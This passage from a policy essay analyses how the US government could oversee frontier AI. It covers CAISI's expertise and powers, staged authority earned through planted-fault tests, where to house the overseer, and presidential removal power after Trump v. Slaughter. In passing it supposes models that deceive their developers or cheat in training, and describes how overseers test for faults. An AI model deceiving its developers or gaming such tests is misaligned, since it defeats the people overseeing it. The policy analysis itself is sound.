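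Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group within the intelligence agencies, with security clearances, that would use secret knowledge of threats to help evaluators improve their tests but would not write the tests itself. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings about its own model, and details of the most dangerous capabilities would stay classified. They want these categories settled before the first classified finding, because security agencies tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

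## Whether legal power builds expertise or must wait for it

Every design so far needs at least a few excellent specialists inside government, and people disagree about how to get them. Some think an overseer should show that it can judge models before it gains the power to stop one. Others think it will never become that good without that power, because able people join an agency, stay and learn the job only if their judgement determines what the agency does.

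The competence-first view is appealing in a field without settled tests. An agency that misjudges models can cost developers a great deal of money by blocking harmless ones, or create false confidence by clearing dangerous ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues that laws become "merely expressions of intent" when agencies cannot carry them out. OpenAI's blueprint also takes the competence-first view and would make testing by CAISI compulsory only once the centre was ready.

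People who want legal power to come first can reply that CAISI might never get that power if it has to build expertise beforehand. An engineer has little reason to spend years becoming the government's best evaluator if developers can ignore the verdicts. Two political scientists made the most precise version of this argument, about the civil service in general.

### Slackers and zealots

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why any official becomes an expert when expertise barely affects pay. In each of their model's two periods, a legislature decides how much discretion to give an official, meaning how far the official may move policy from a standing rule. The outcome depends on both the policy and circumstances that only an expert can see in advance.

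Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy outcomes, while the rest, the "slackers", care only about pay and effort. The legislature cannot tell them apart. After the first period, each official can stay or leave.

The argument rests on a few assumptions:

- Private jobs pay more than government.
- Becoming an expert takes too much effort to be worthwhile for one period, but a zealot would do it for two.
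- At least part of what officials learn is useless elsewhere, such as the details of an agency's records.
- The legislature cannot pay a bonus for expertise.
- Zealots want somewhat different outcomes from the legislature.

Some of this expertise is useless in other jobs, so an official who invests in it takes a risk. The agency could eliminate the job, ignore the official's advice, or use the expertise for something the official opposes. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

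Slackers never learn, because learning costs effort and earns them nothing, and they leave when a better-paid job comes up. A zealot who has become an expert will stay if

E(D₂) − N(D₁) > (w − r) + zc

Here E(D₂) is how much the zealot values the policy an expert would make with second-period discretion D₂, and N(D₁) is the value of what a newcomer without expertise would do with first-period discretion D₁. The term w − r is the gap between outside and government pay, z is the share of zealots among recruits, and c is the cost of learning. In words, the influence gained by staying has to outweigh the pay given up plus an allowance for the chance that a replacement would also become an expert.

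Because zealots still care about policy after they leave, they find it easier to leave when they expect another zealot to replace them. A large supply of committed applicants can therefore weaken each expert's reason to stay.

Job security matters as well, because officials put more effort into learning when they are more likely to keep their jobs. If they expect to lose their jobs after one period, none of them will become experts, however much discretion the legislature offers. Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials need both discretion and job security to become experts.

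Gailmard and Patty's model has two possible outcomes. In one, the legislature allows no discretion, nobody develops expertise, and everybody leaves after a period of clerical work. In the other, which they call "politicized competence", zealots, who care about policy, develop expertise and stay, and the legislature gives them discretion. Neither outcome produces a neutral expert who faithfully does what the legislature wants, because people without a stake in policy have no reason to develop expertise.

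Experts with strong views may pursue outcomes that Congress doesn't want. Suppose we measure outcomes on a scale of caution, where Congress wants 0 and the expert wants 2. If new models turn out to be far more dangerous than expected, the existing rule might produce −4. An expert with full discretion would tighten the rule until the outcome is 2, which is closer to what Congress wanted. But if the models are only slightly more dangerous than expected and the rule would produce −1, the expert would still move the outcome to 2, and Congress would have done better with the rule. Congress therefore benefits from delegating when surprises are larger than its disagreement with the expert, which seems likely for frontier AI.

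Limits on discretion can reduce how far the expert pulls outcomes away from what Congress wants. If the expert can move the rule by only 3 points, the outcome after the large surprise is −1, which suits Congress better than 2. For an AI overseer, the law could limit discretion by listing the grounds for refusing a model. Such limits would matter because people who take a large pay cut to judge frontier models will often be those who fear AI most.

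Gailmard and Patty's model fits AI badly in one respect. They assume that outside pay does not rise so steeply with expertise that even slackers would acquire it. In AI it might, because two years of testing AI systems for a government would make most engineers more valuable to a developer. Slackers could then learn the job in order to leave it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this kind of model and found that the personnel rules that sort zealots from slackers are quite different in agencies whose expertise has value in the private sector.

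### A worked example of the decision to stay

A hypothetical specialist gives up $450,000 a year to work in government, and would value having every verdict acted on at $500,000 a year. If officials or developers act on only some of the verdicts, the job is worth that fraction of $500,000 to the specialist. The specialist stays only if they are at least 90% likely to act on a verdict (450,000 ÷ 500,000).

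| Pay given up each year | Lowest chance of action at which the specialist stays |
| --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 1.0 |
| $450,000 | 0.9 |
| $300,000 | 0.6 |
| $150,000 | 0.3 |
| $50,000 | 0.1 |

Each $50,000 cut from the pay gap lowers the threshold by 0.1. If the gap is more than $500,000, no amount of influence will keep this specialist. An agency whose verdicts lead to action three times in ten would have to shrink the gap to $150,000 to keep them.

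A specialist has less reason to stay if a replacement would often reach the same verdict. If a successor would do so half the time, the specialist gives up only half as much influence by leaving, worth at most $250,000 a year. With a pay gap of $150,000, the threshold for staying then doubles to 0.6. With a gap of $450,000, the specialist leaves even if every verdict is acted on.

Job security also matters in this example. Ignoring replacements again, a specialist who gives up $450,000 and sees every verdict acted on comes out $50,000 a year ahead. If learning the job took effort worth $80,000, the specialist would need to stay more than a year and a half to recover it. A specialist who expected a new minister to close the unit next year wouldn't make that effort.

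### Why officials say they want to leave

There is some evidence that influence over policy keeps officials in their jobs. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2012) used what was then the largest survey of US federal executives, from 2007 and 2008. Executives were more likely to say they intended to leave when they thought senior civil servants in their agency had little influence over policy.

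Skills that were useful only inside the agency made people less likely to plan to leave, which is consistent with the model. But where private employers were keen to hire, that effect disappeared and seemed to reverse. Private employers are very keen to hire AI evaluators, so a body overseeing AI cannot count on specialised knowledge to keep its staff from leaving.

Bertelli and Lewis use the Federal Emergency Management Agency as an example of how such departures can weaken an agency. When Hurricane Katrina approached in 2005, between 15 and 20 percent of the agency's jobs were vacant. Many of the managers who had handled the response to the September 11 attacks had left, some of them unhappy about political interference or the agency's merger into a larger department.

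Vanderbilt University's *Study aimed at keeping executive expertise in government* (2013) presents influence over decisions as the best way to keep officials from leaving for better-paid jobs, but its survey can't support so strong a claim. The survey recorded whether officials planned to leave, not whether they did, and officials who are already fed up may both rate their agency's influence low and plan to leave.

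Influence can also make officials easier to hire away. *A foot out the door* (2023), a study of federal personnel and lobbying records, found that officials were more likely to become lobbyists if they had gained policy expertise in government or worked close to political decisions. A developer would pay well for someone who had helped decide which models to block. Giving evaluators power might therefore widen the pay gap it was supposed to offset, unless the law made them wait before joining a company they had judged.

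### When an agency gets power before it is competent

*Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) makes the best formal case for caution. It argues that officials in a weak agency have less incentive to obey the law, so politicians find it harder to get the actions they want.

*Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, a companion chapter by Huber and McCarty, explains the mechanism, defining capacity as how reliably officials achieve the result they intend. Outcomes miss the policy an official aims for by a random amount, and the misses are larger in weaker agencies. The law sets a permitted range, and officials may be penalized if the outcome falls outside it.

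Low capacity makes every programme less valuable because errors are larger, and it also discourages officials from trying to comply with the law. An evaluator with accurate tests can nearly always satisfy the law by making an effort, so a modest penalty is enough to secure obedience. If the tests are very poor, officials will often break the law by accident, so effort makes less difference and they have less reason to set aside their own preferences. In the model, when penalties are light, doubling the largest possible error halves how far a law can move officials from the policy they prefer.

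Legislators therefore have to give weak agencies looser instructions, or officials will ignore the instructions altogether. But with frontier AI, most people would want to bind an inexperienced regulator tightly. If Congress told a weak agency to block any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, its staff could not reliably identify those models and would probably fall back on their own views about AI.

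Huber and McCarty also describe a trap in which low capacity gives politicians little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or other institutions, such as courts, that policy depends on. A government could withhold powers from its AI institute because the institute is weak, and then see no reason to fund it because it lacks powers.

*Trust and Policy Capacity* (Sisak and Swank, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, officials work hard on proposals if politicians will adopt even those whose quality they cannot judge. If politicians reject everything they cannot judge, officials make little effort, which makes the rejections sensible. Either pattern can sustain itself in the same country. Visible failures are more common when politicians trust officials, because more proposals go ahead. So an overseer that makes more public mistakes after gaining new powers has not necessarily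 become less competent.

Neither of the two main models supports giving wide powers to an agency that has no prospect of becoming competent. The Huber and McCarty chapter treats capacity as fixed and does not explain where it comes from. Gailmard and Patty explain how officials become experts, but the legislature in their model gives no discretion to officials it expects to remain ignorant. The disagreement is over whether an agency can become competent without being promised any power.

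There is little evidence to settle this question. According to theories of delegation, how much control politicians give up depends on an agency's expertise, but *Bureaucratic Autonomy and the Policymaking Capacity of United States Agencies, 1998–2021* argues that scholars have not tested these theories with good measures of expertise.

### What UK AISI suggests

UK AISI is evidence against the simple version of the power-first argument. It has never been able to block a model, yet it attracted strong staff and built a good record of finding faults.

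One explanation is that the institute's verdicts often lead to action even without legal power. OpenAI fixed safeguards that the institute had broken, so an evaluator there might reasonably put the chance of action at 0.9 for a flaw that takes a week to repair. The chance would be much lower for advice to withhold a finished model. But legal power does not guarantee specialists any influence, as CAISI's staff found when their own department restricted Anthropic's models. The result in the worked example depends on whether anybody acts on the verdict, and a statute is only one way to make that happen.

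Staff may also value things that Gailmard and Patty's model leaves out. Few jobs outside the leading companies offer early access to unreleased AI models, and the experience is worth money later. These benefits do more to explain why people join than why they stay. Gailmard and Patty are mainly concerned with why people stay, and in their model even slackers take the job for a while.

Some people may have joined the institute because they expected it to gain powers. A proposed frontier AI bill would have made evaluation compulsory, but ministers have since ruled that out for now. If the prospect of power was keeping committed staff there, more of them should leave over the next year or two. If they stay, the argument will look weak for AI, or at least the prospect of power will seem to matter less to them than the appeal of the work.

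### Comparing the FDA, the EU and UK AISI

A comparison from April 2026 seems at first to favour bodies with legal power. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI on six questions drawn from political theory. Each rating was strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means that an arrangement partly meets a requirement but has weaknesses it cannot fix without reform, and "failing" means that it does not meet the core of the requirement at all. The ratings for three of the six were:

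| Question | FDA (AI medical devices) | EU AI Act | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are there public reasons that people could accept? | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
| Must those responsible explain themselves and face consequences? | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| Can outsiders correct or stop the AI? | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
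| Does authority sit at the right level of government? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Would the arrangement cope with shocks? | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Number strained or failing | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The FDA's one weak rating reflects workforce cuts of about 15 percent. UK AISI's failing grade is for its lack of legal power. The European law has stronger powers on paper than people to use them. By early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities it requires. (The ratings predate the Commission's own enforcement powers over general-purpose models.)

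These scores provide little evidence about whether power builds expertise, because none of the six questions measures how good an agency's staff are. On the question about correcting or stopping the AI, lacking legal power counts as a defect in itself, so a powerless body scores badly however skilled it is.

The sample is also too small to show whether legal power, age or the difficulty of the task explains the gap. The FDA has legal power, but it has also regulated since 1906, and most of the AI devices it handles do one narrow job, whereas UK AISI has no legal power, is three years old and tests the most capable models in the world. Rost says that six cases are too few to separate the quality of an institution's design from the capability of the AI it oversees, and offers the patterns as hypotheses.

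One analyst made all the ratings. Rost lists two of the EU's "adequate" ratings, on the level of government and on coping with shocks, as borderline with "strained". If a second analyst rated both "strained", the EU would have five weak ratings, one more than UK AISI, and the apparent advantage of legal power over a voluntary institute would disappear.

### Powers that grow with competence

A staged law would set out in advance which powers an overseer will gain and what it must do to earn them. Gailmard and Patty's model provides some support for this approach. In it, the legislature gives new officials moderate discretion, because some of them may never learn, and gives those who have become experts at least as much. The prospect of that later discretion makes learning worthwhile for officials.

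The plans from Hassabis and OpenAI both have stages, but neither guarantees that the overseer will gain the power to block releases as it becomes more competent. Under OpenAI's plan, someone would also have to decide when CAISI was ready.

The agency should probably get a legal right of access first, because it cannot show that it judges models well if companies can refuse to supply them. In the first stage, it could inspect models, training records and logs of internal use. In the second stage, it could delay a release for a few weeks, and in the third, it could block one.

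To move up a stage, the overseer would have to pass a test. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office could supply ten pairs of models, identical except for a fault planted in one of each pair, and ask the overseer to pick out the faulty ones. Pairs are better than faulty models alone because an overseer could find every fault in the latter by flagging everything. Random guessing would get nine or more right only about 1 percent of the time. The same body could also check whether the overseer's past warnings had come true after release. Planted faults will be easier to find than some real ones, so passing would show only basic skill.

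The early stages cannot last long. Suppose that the specialist in the worked example sees action on 30 percent of verdicts in the first stage and on all of them later. With a pay gap of $450,000, each year of waiting leaves the specialist $300,000 worse off and each later year only $50,000 better off, so it takes six years of full power to make up for one year of waiting. With a gap of $250,000, a year of waiting leaves the specialist $100,000 worse off and each later year $250,000 better off, so the specialist breaks even in about five months. Staging therefore suits an agency that can pay fairly well, because one that cannot would lose its best people before they reached the stage meant to keep them. Gailmard and Patty likewise warn that holding discretion artificially low at the start may hasten zealots' departure.

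Politicians who dislike regulation could also keep the overseer from ever qualifying, by cutting its budget or appointing a weak director. Sisak and Swank show why this might be rational. In a polarised country, a politician sceptical of intervention may choose a less capable official to deter a more interventionist successor from acting. A staged law could make this harder by fixing the dates of the tests, funding them in advance and granting the next power automatically when the overseer passes. Opponents would then have to repeal the power openly.

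None of this helps if a plainly dangerous model appears during the first stage. In the meantime, a minister could hold an emergency power to stop a model, provided the overseer's specialists assess it first or, if there is no time, within days of the order. That would also give the specialists some influence from the start.

The law would need to specify what happens if the agency later becomes less competent. Retesting it every few years and withdrawing powers after a failure would protect companies from an agency that had lost its best staff. But if one failed test could remove those powers immediately, specialists would have less reason to commit to the job. A second test within six months, before any power lapsed, would give the agency time to recover.

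## Whether a separate home improves judgement

An overseer needs a place in government while it earns its powers, and people disagree about whether that place affects how well it judges. Supporters of a standalone body think that evaluators who share a department with people promoting the industry will become lenient towards it. Others would keep the overseer inside a department because it needs the department's staff, confidential information and contacts. Several agencies could also examine the same models, so that one can catch what another misses. Researchers have studied all of these arrangements in other industries, and their results don't favour any of them outright.

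### Goals that are hard to measure

CAISI has to both help the American AI industry and find out whether the industry's models are dangerous. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains why an agency in that position may neglect one of its goals even if its staff are honest and no company has captured it.

The argument combines two results from the economics of delegation. Officials have a reason to avoid a task if doing more of it makes the agency's other tasks harder. They also put their effort into results that are easy to measure, because Congress rewards or punishes the agency for the results it can see. An agency will therefore do worst on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants, because the distortion comes from the rewards.

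Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which critics have accused of putting timber ahead of its other duties. Officials can easily count the timber they sell, but rare animals that hide from people are much harder to count.

CAISI can easily count the agreements it signs, the standards it publishes and the foreign models it assesses. It is much harder to show that an evaluation stopped a model from deceiving someone, and a long investigation of a model's alignment could delay a product that the rest of the Commerce Department wants to promote. If Biber's theory is right, we should therefore expect CAISI to neglect alignment. Alignment is not among its five focus areas, which fits that prediction, but political instructions could explain the omission just as well.

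Making the AI regulator a separate agency would remove only part of the problem. The FDA has no duty to promote drug companies, but it must by law review drugs promptly as well as keep unsafe ones off the market. The days a review takes are easier to count than the injuries it prevents, which tempts the agency to hurry. A standalone AI regulator with a 30-day deadline would face the same temptation. It would also find a model's hacking ability easier to score than its honesty, so it might neglect alignment even if safety were its only goal.

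Biber discusses other remedies, including ordering an agency to develop better measures of the neglected goal. The planted-fault test described earlier would be one such measure, because an overseer that had neglected its alignment work would publicly fail. But an agency's staff may resist measures that don't fit their idea of its mission, so somebody outside the agency should probably run the test.

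### A comparison of 144 agencies

The broadest evidence on mixed missions comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral dissertation that became a book in 2017. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan calculated an average goal score for each of 144 agencies from their 1,062 programmes, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

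| Kind of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 mixed agencies scored 9 points below the average for the other 106. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about the same when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and allowed for their funding.

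These figures support separation, but they don't fit the usual explanation, that an agency's other work crowds out regulation. The mixed agencies scored about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and the rest of their work (48.2). Their employees were slightly less likely to say with confidence that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (29 percent, against 32 percent elsewhere). That confusion explained only part of the gap between the mixed agencies and the others.

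*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. CAISI is in this position because it both helps and tests the same companies.

The scores have obvious weaknesses. President George W. Bush's budget office did the grading, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored much higher. A difference in reputation roughly as large as that between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department was associated with 11 extra points. The gap for mixed agencies remained when Carrigan controlled for reputation, but the sample included only 11 pure regulators.

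A more serious problem is that Congress doesn't combine missions at random. It may put two jobs in one agency because they are hard to do separately, and such jobs might get low scores anywhere. We therefore can't infer from the comparison what would happen to CAISI if Congress moved it.

In the book, Carrigan argues that a mixed agency can still do better than two separate ones, because conflicting goals may depend on tasks that help each other. The Federal Reserve's defenders made this case after the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy. An agency can reduce confusion by keeping its two groups of staff apart, but it then loses the collaboration that was probably the reason for combining them. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model and concludes that coordination matters more precisely when confusion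 about priorities does more damage.

### The offshore drilling regulator

Until 2010, one agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, sold offshore drilling leases, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing, led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

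Carrigan doubts that the agency's structure caused its weak regulation. The staff who collected revenue worked almost entirely apart from those who dealt with offshore drilling, so collecting money seems unlikely to have distracted the safety regulators. The Interior Department had designed the agency this way in 1982, after one of the agency's predecessors had neglected some of its goals in favour of others.

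Leasing and safety regulation were much closer together, and Carrigan accepts that this allowed development to take priority over safety. But the Interior Department had combined them because the two agencies that previously shared the work had failed to coordinate it. Carrigan attributes the emphasis on development mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more drilling and would have put the same pressure on a separate safety agency.

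If Carrigan is right, moving CAISI would do little to protect its verdicts from pressure by Congress, or by a president with power over CAISI's director, to release models quickly. Separation may still help, though. In the drilling case, the head of a separate safety agency can at least disagree with the leasing agency in public, whereas a boss in charge of both offices can settle their argument before anyone outside hears of it.

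The breakup also gives some idea of how long a reorganisation takes. Interior had a separate revenue office by October 2010, but it did not formally split safety from leasing until October 2011, about 17 months after Salazar's announcement. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission is the closest precedent for separating an industry's overseer from its promoters. The commission had to both promote nuclear power and ensure its safety. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly argued that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress assigned responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

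The split fixed the formal conflict of interest, because the safety regulators no longer answered to commissioners who were also responsible for the industry's growth. It did much less to change how the regulators thought, since many of them had come from the old commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter set up an inquiry under John Kemeny. It found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency, and that the agency had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to give enough attention to safety overall. Biber's theory would also predict this focus on licensing, because licences are easy to count.

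In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Japan's government also decided to move nuclear regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to the environment ministry. Critics had blamed the regulator's weakness on its place in the ministry that promoted the industry.

The American split also left the laboratories that design nuclear weapons with the promotional half of the old commission, and that half became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The safety regulator was independent but relied on another department for much of its research. An AI overseer that left its department could end up in the same position, especially if its tests depended on secret knowledge.

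### When examiners take turns

Using several overseers avoids relying on one agency's judgement, and American banking provides an unusually good test of the idea. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state officials have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, swapping every 12 or 18 months depending mainly on the bank's size. Because the turns follow a set schedule, neither side should systematically get the weaker banks. Any lasting difference in the ratings they give the same bank should therefore come from the examiners.

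Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues made this comparison in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; final version 2014), using confidential bank ratings from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, even though both applied the same rules. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest on management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Similarly, two AI overseers would probably agree more about how many software flaws a model can exploit than about whether its developer takes alignment seriously.

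The ratings affected how banks behaved. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed, and dealing with the failures cost more, where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. But Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

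The state supervisors' professional association, CSBS (2012), objected strongly to an earlier draft. It pointed out that federal and state officials talk throughout the process and often take part in the same examinations, so a rating may reflect the judgement of both. It also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be right, since local officials may understand a local economy better.

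The point about coordination is a weak defence, because examiners who confer should give more similar ratings. The point about harshness is stronger, because high failure rates alone don't prove that state examiners were too lenient. A weak economy could have caused both the soft ratings and the failures. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if state examiners had been more lenient towards it than federal ones. That makes it harder to believe that the state examiners knew something the federal ones had missed.

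CSBS also called the tension between the two supervisors productive, and one of the study's results offers some support for this. Supervision was stricter before the rotation began, when federal and state officials both oversaw a bank in every period, than after they started taking turns.

Suppose one AI overseer finds 80 percent of serious faults and another finds 40 percent. If they take turns, they will find 60 percent on average. If both examine every model and their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6) and find 88 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because two overseers using similar tests tend to miss the same faults.

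Letting developers choose between the two would be a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions about which states to enter were related to how lenient the examiners there were. A frontier developer could seek out lenient examiners more easily than a bank, because it doesn't need to move any branches.

### Making overlapping agencies work together

Even a powerful single regulator would have to share some of its work. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that overlap between agencies is inevitable in the American system and that merging them won't eliminate it. They quote President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. An independent AI agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking and the Energy Department's knowledge of nuclear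 weapons, and the Commerce Department would still run export controls.

The law professors Freeman and Rossi describe several ways to manage overlap between agencies. Congress can let one agency consult another, or require it to. It can go further and make the deciding agency respond publicly to the advice, or treat the advice as the default position. Its strongest option is to bar one agency from acting until the other agrees. Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what, or write rules together, as the environmental and road-safety regulators did for cars. The White House can coordinate agencies too, through its policy offices and its review of new rules.

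Congress can use the same tools to protect a goal that an agency tends to neglect. Biber compares agencies that can only comment on another agency's decisions with agencies that can block those decisions. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service can make a binding finding that another agency's project would threaten an endangered species, and citizens can go to court to enforce it. Binding powers protect the neglected goal better but cause more delay and lawsuits.

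The export controls on Anthropic's models in June show why these details matter more than where an agency sits in government. CAISI was in the same department as the officials who imposed the controls but had little influence. Requiring those officials to respond to its findings in writing could have given it more.

Requiring CAISI's agreement would go too far, because a timid or understaffed CAISI could then prevent the government from stopping a dangerous model. A duty to respond within a few days would suit an emergency better. The same duty should apply when officials want to clear a model despite a serious finding by the evaluators.

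### Where to put CAISI

American lawmakers have proposed several homes for CAISI, the government's AI evaluator, and the least disruptive option is to leave it inside NIST. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to do that and to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, compared with the up to $10 million Congress had provided for 2026. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the figure to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments.

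NIST does not regulate companies, so it is a natural place for an advisory institute. Putting officials there who issued licences or ordered companies to stop a release would be awkward, because developers might become more guarded with the rest of NIST.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft that Obernolte and Trahan later reworked into the FRONTIER Act, would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would have appointed its director, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. The extra money and higher pay would probably improve CAISI's judgement more than leaving NIST would.

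Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, welcomed the idea of turning CAISI into a regulator separate from NIST, but doubted that Commerce would prioritise the job. Howard Lutnick, the secretary, had generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock still thought that creating the legal structure could be worthwhile, because the government can't build expertise in the middle of a crisis and the structure might be used if attitudes changed later. But a director chosen by the secretary would have little protection from the department's interest in promoting American AI.

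As introduced in 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put a compulsory evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The two senators were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on it in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The Department of Energy's advantage is its national laboratories, which have secure buildings, powerful computers and staff cleared to work with nuclear secrets. These laboratories make the department the obvious place to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. Its advantage is smaller for testing hacking, where the NSA has more experience. It is smaller still for testing alignment, because an evaluator checking whether a model cheated during training needs the developer's records much more than a secure building.

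Moving the evaluators to the Department of Energy would still leave them among people who promote AI. The department encourages scientists to use AI and works with leading AI companies, so it too would have to support the companies it was judging.

CAISI could also use the Energy Department's laboratories without moving there. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the department and NIST would run a joint programme for testing AI systems, and the laboratories would charge for their help unless the commerce secretary waived the fee. These charges could be a problem if CAISI's budget is small. A $5 million charge would take a quarter of the budget under the House Science Committee's version, but only a twentieth under the draft.

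Putting the overseer outside every department would separate it most clearly from those who promote the industry, but it would require building a new organisation and negotiating access to other agencies' secrets. Congress compromised when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the financial crisis. As Carrigan explains, the bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but the Fed's governors cannot review its rules, enforcement or budget.

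A similar law could leave CAISI in Commerce but give it a separate budget and the right to publish its findings without the secretary's approval. The right to publish seems especially valuable because the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from releasing its model reports in June. Staying in Commerce would also keep the evaluators close to the export-control officials, who would have to respond to their findings.

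How far CAISI should be separated from the work of promoting the AI industry depends on its powers. While it only advises, its friendly relationship with developers helps it get access to their models, so promotion and testing support each other to some extent. If CAISI could block a release, the same officials would be seeking a company's goodwill while deciding whether it could release its main product. Congress should therefore move the promotional work to another part of Commerce before giving CAISI that power.

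The case for moving the testers themselves is weaker. A move could take a year or more, and CAISI is small enough that losing a few specialists in the process would hurt. If lawmakers think Energy's facilities would make a large difference, they could first have CAISI send a team to one of the laboratories for six months. The team and the colleagues who stayed behind would test the same models, and Congress could see whether the team found anything the others missed.

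## Whether an overseer can be protected from political control

Moving an overseer out of the Commerce Department would do little for its independence if the president could still fire its director. If its evaluators found that a new model deceives its developer, and the White House wanted the model released anyway, a director who could be fired that afternoon would have a reason to soften the report. For most of a century, Congress protected some agencies from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress generally cannot impose such limits.

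### The traditional protections

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had most of the usual protections. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) lists them. Five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The president chose them with the Senate's consent, but could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The FTC did not have independent funding, unlike the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which is funded by its own income instead of a yearly budget from Congress.

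With five staggered seven-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president would normally fill about three of the five in a four-year term. But President Trump gained control of the FTC much sooner. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he named a new chair on his first day in office in 2025, and the old chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. Filling that vacancy gave his party a majority.

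So removal protection mainly kept minority members in office. Two Democrats would have lost most votes, but they could have read the same files as the majority and objected in public. On a commission that judged AI models, minority members might be the only people free to reveal that their colleagues had ignored the evaluators.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being fired without cause.

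On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can remove them. The FTC makes binding rules, sues companies and decides cases against them, and the Court counted all of this as executive power.

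The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not fully define executive power but said that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. By that standard, a regulator that licensed frontier models or ordered a company to withdraw one would be exercising executive power.

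On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025, saying she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that "cause" for removing a governor must mean unfitness for the job, and that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so.

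The Court also said that the governors' protection is constitutional because the Federal Reserve continues a tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy. It pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which had operated independently of the president.

An AI regulator has no such predecessor. Congress could house the regulator inside the Federal Reserve, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to try to extend the Fed's exemption to it. This would probably fail, because the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of that bureau's director in 2020.

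### What Congress can still do

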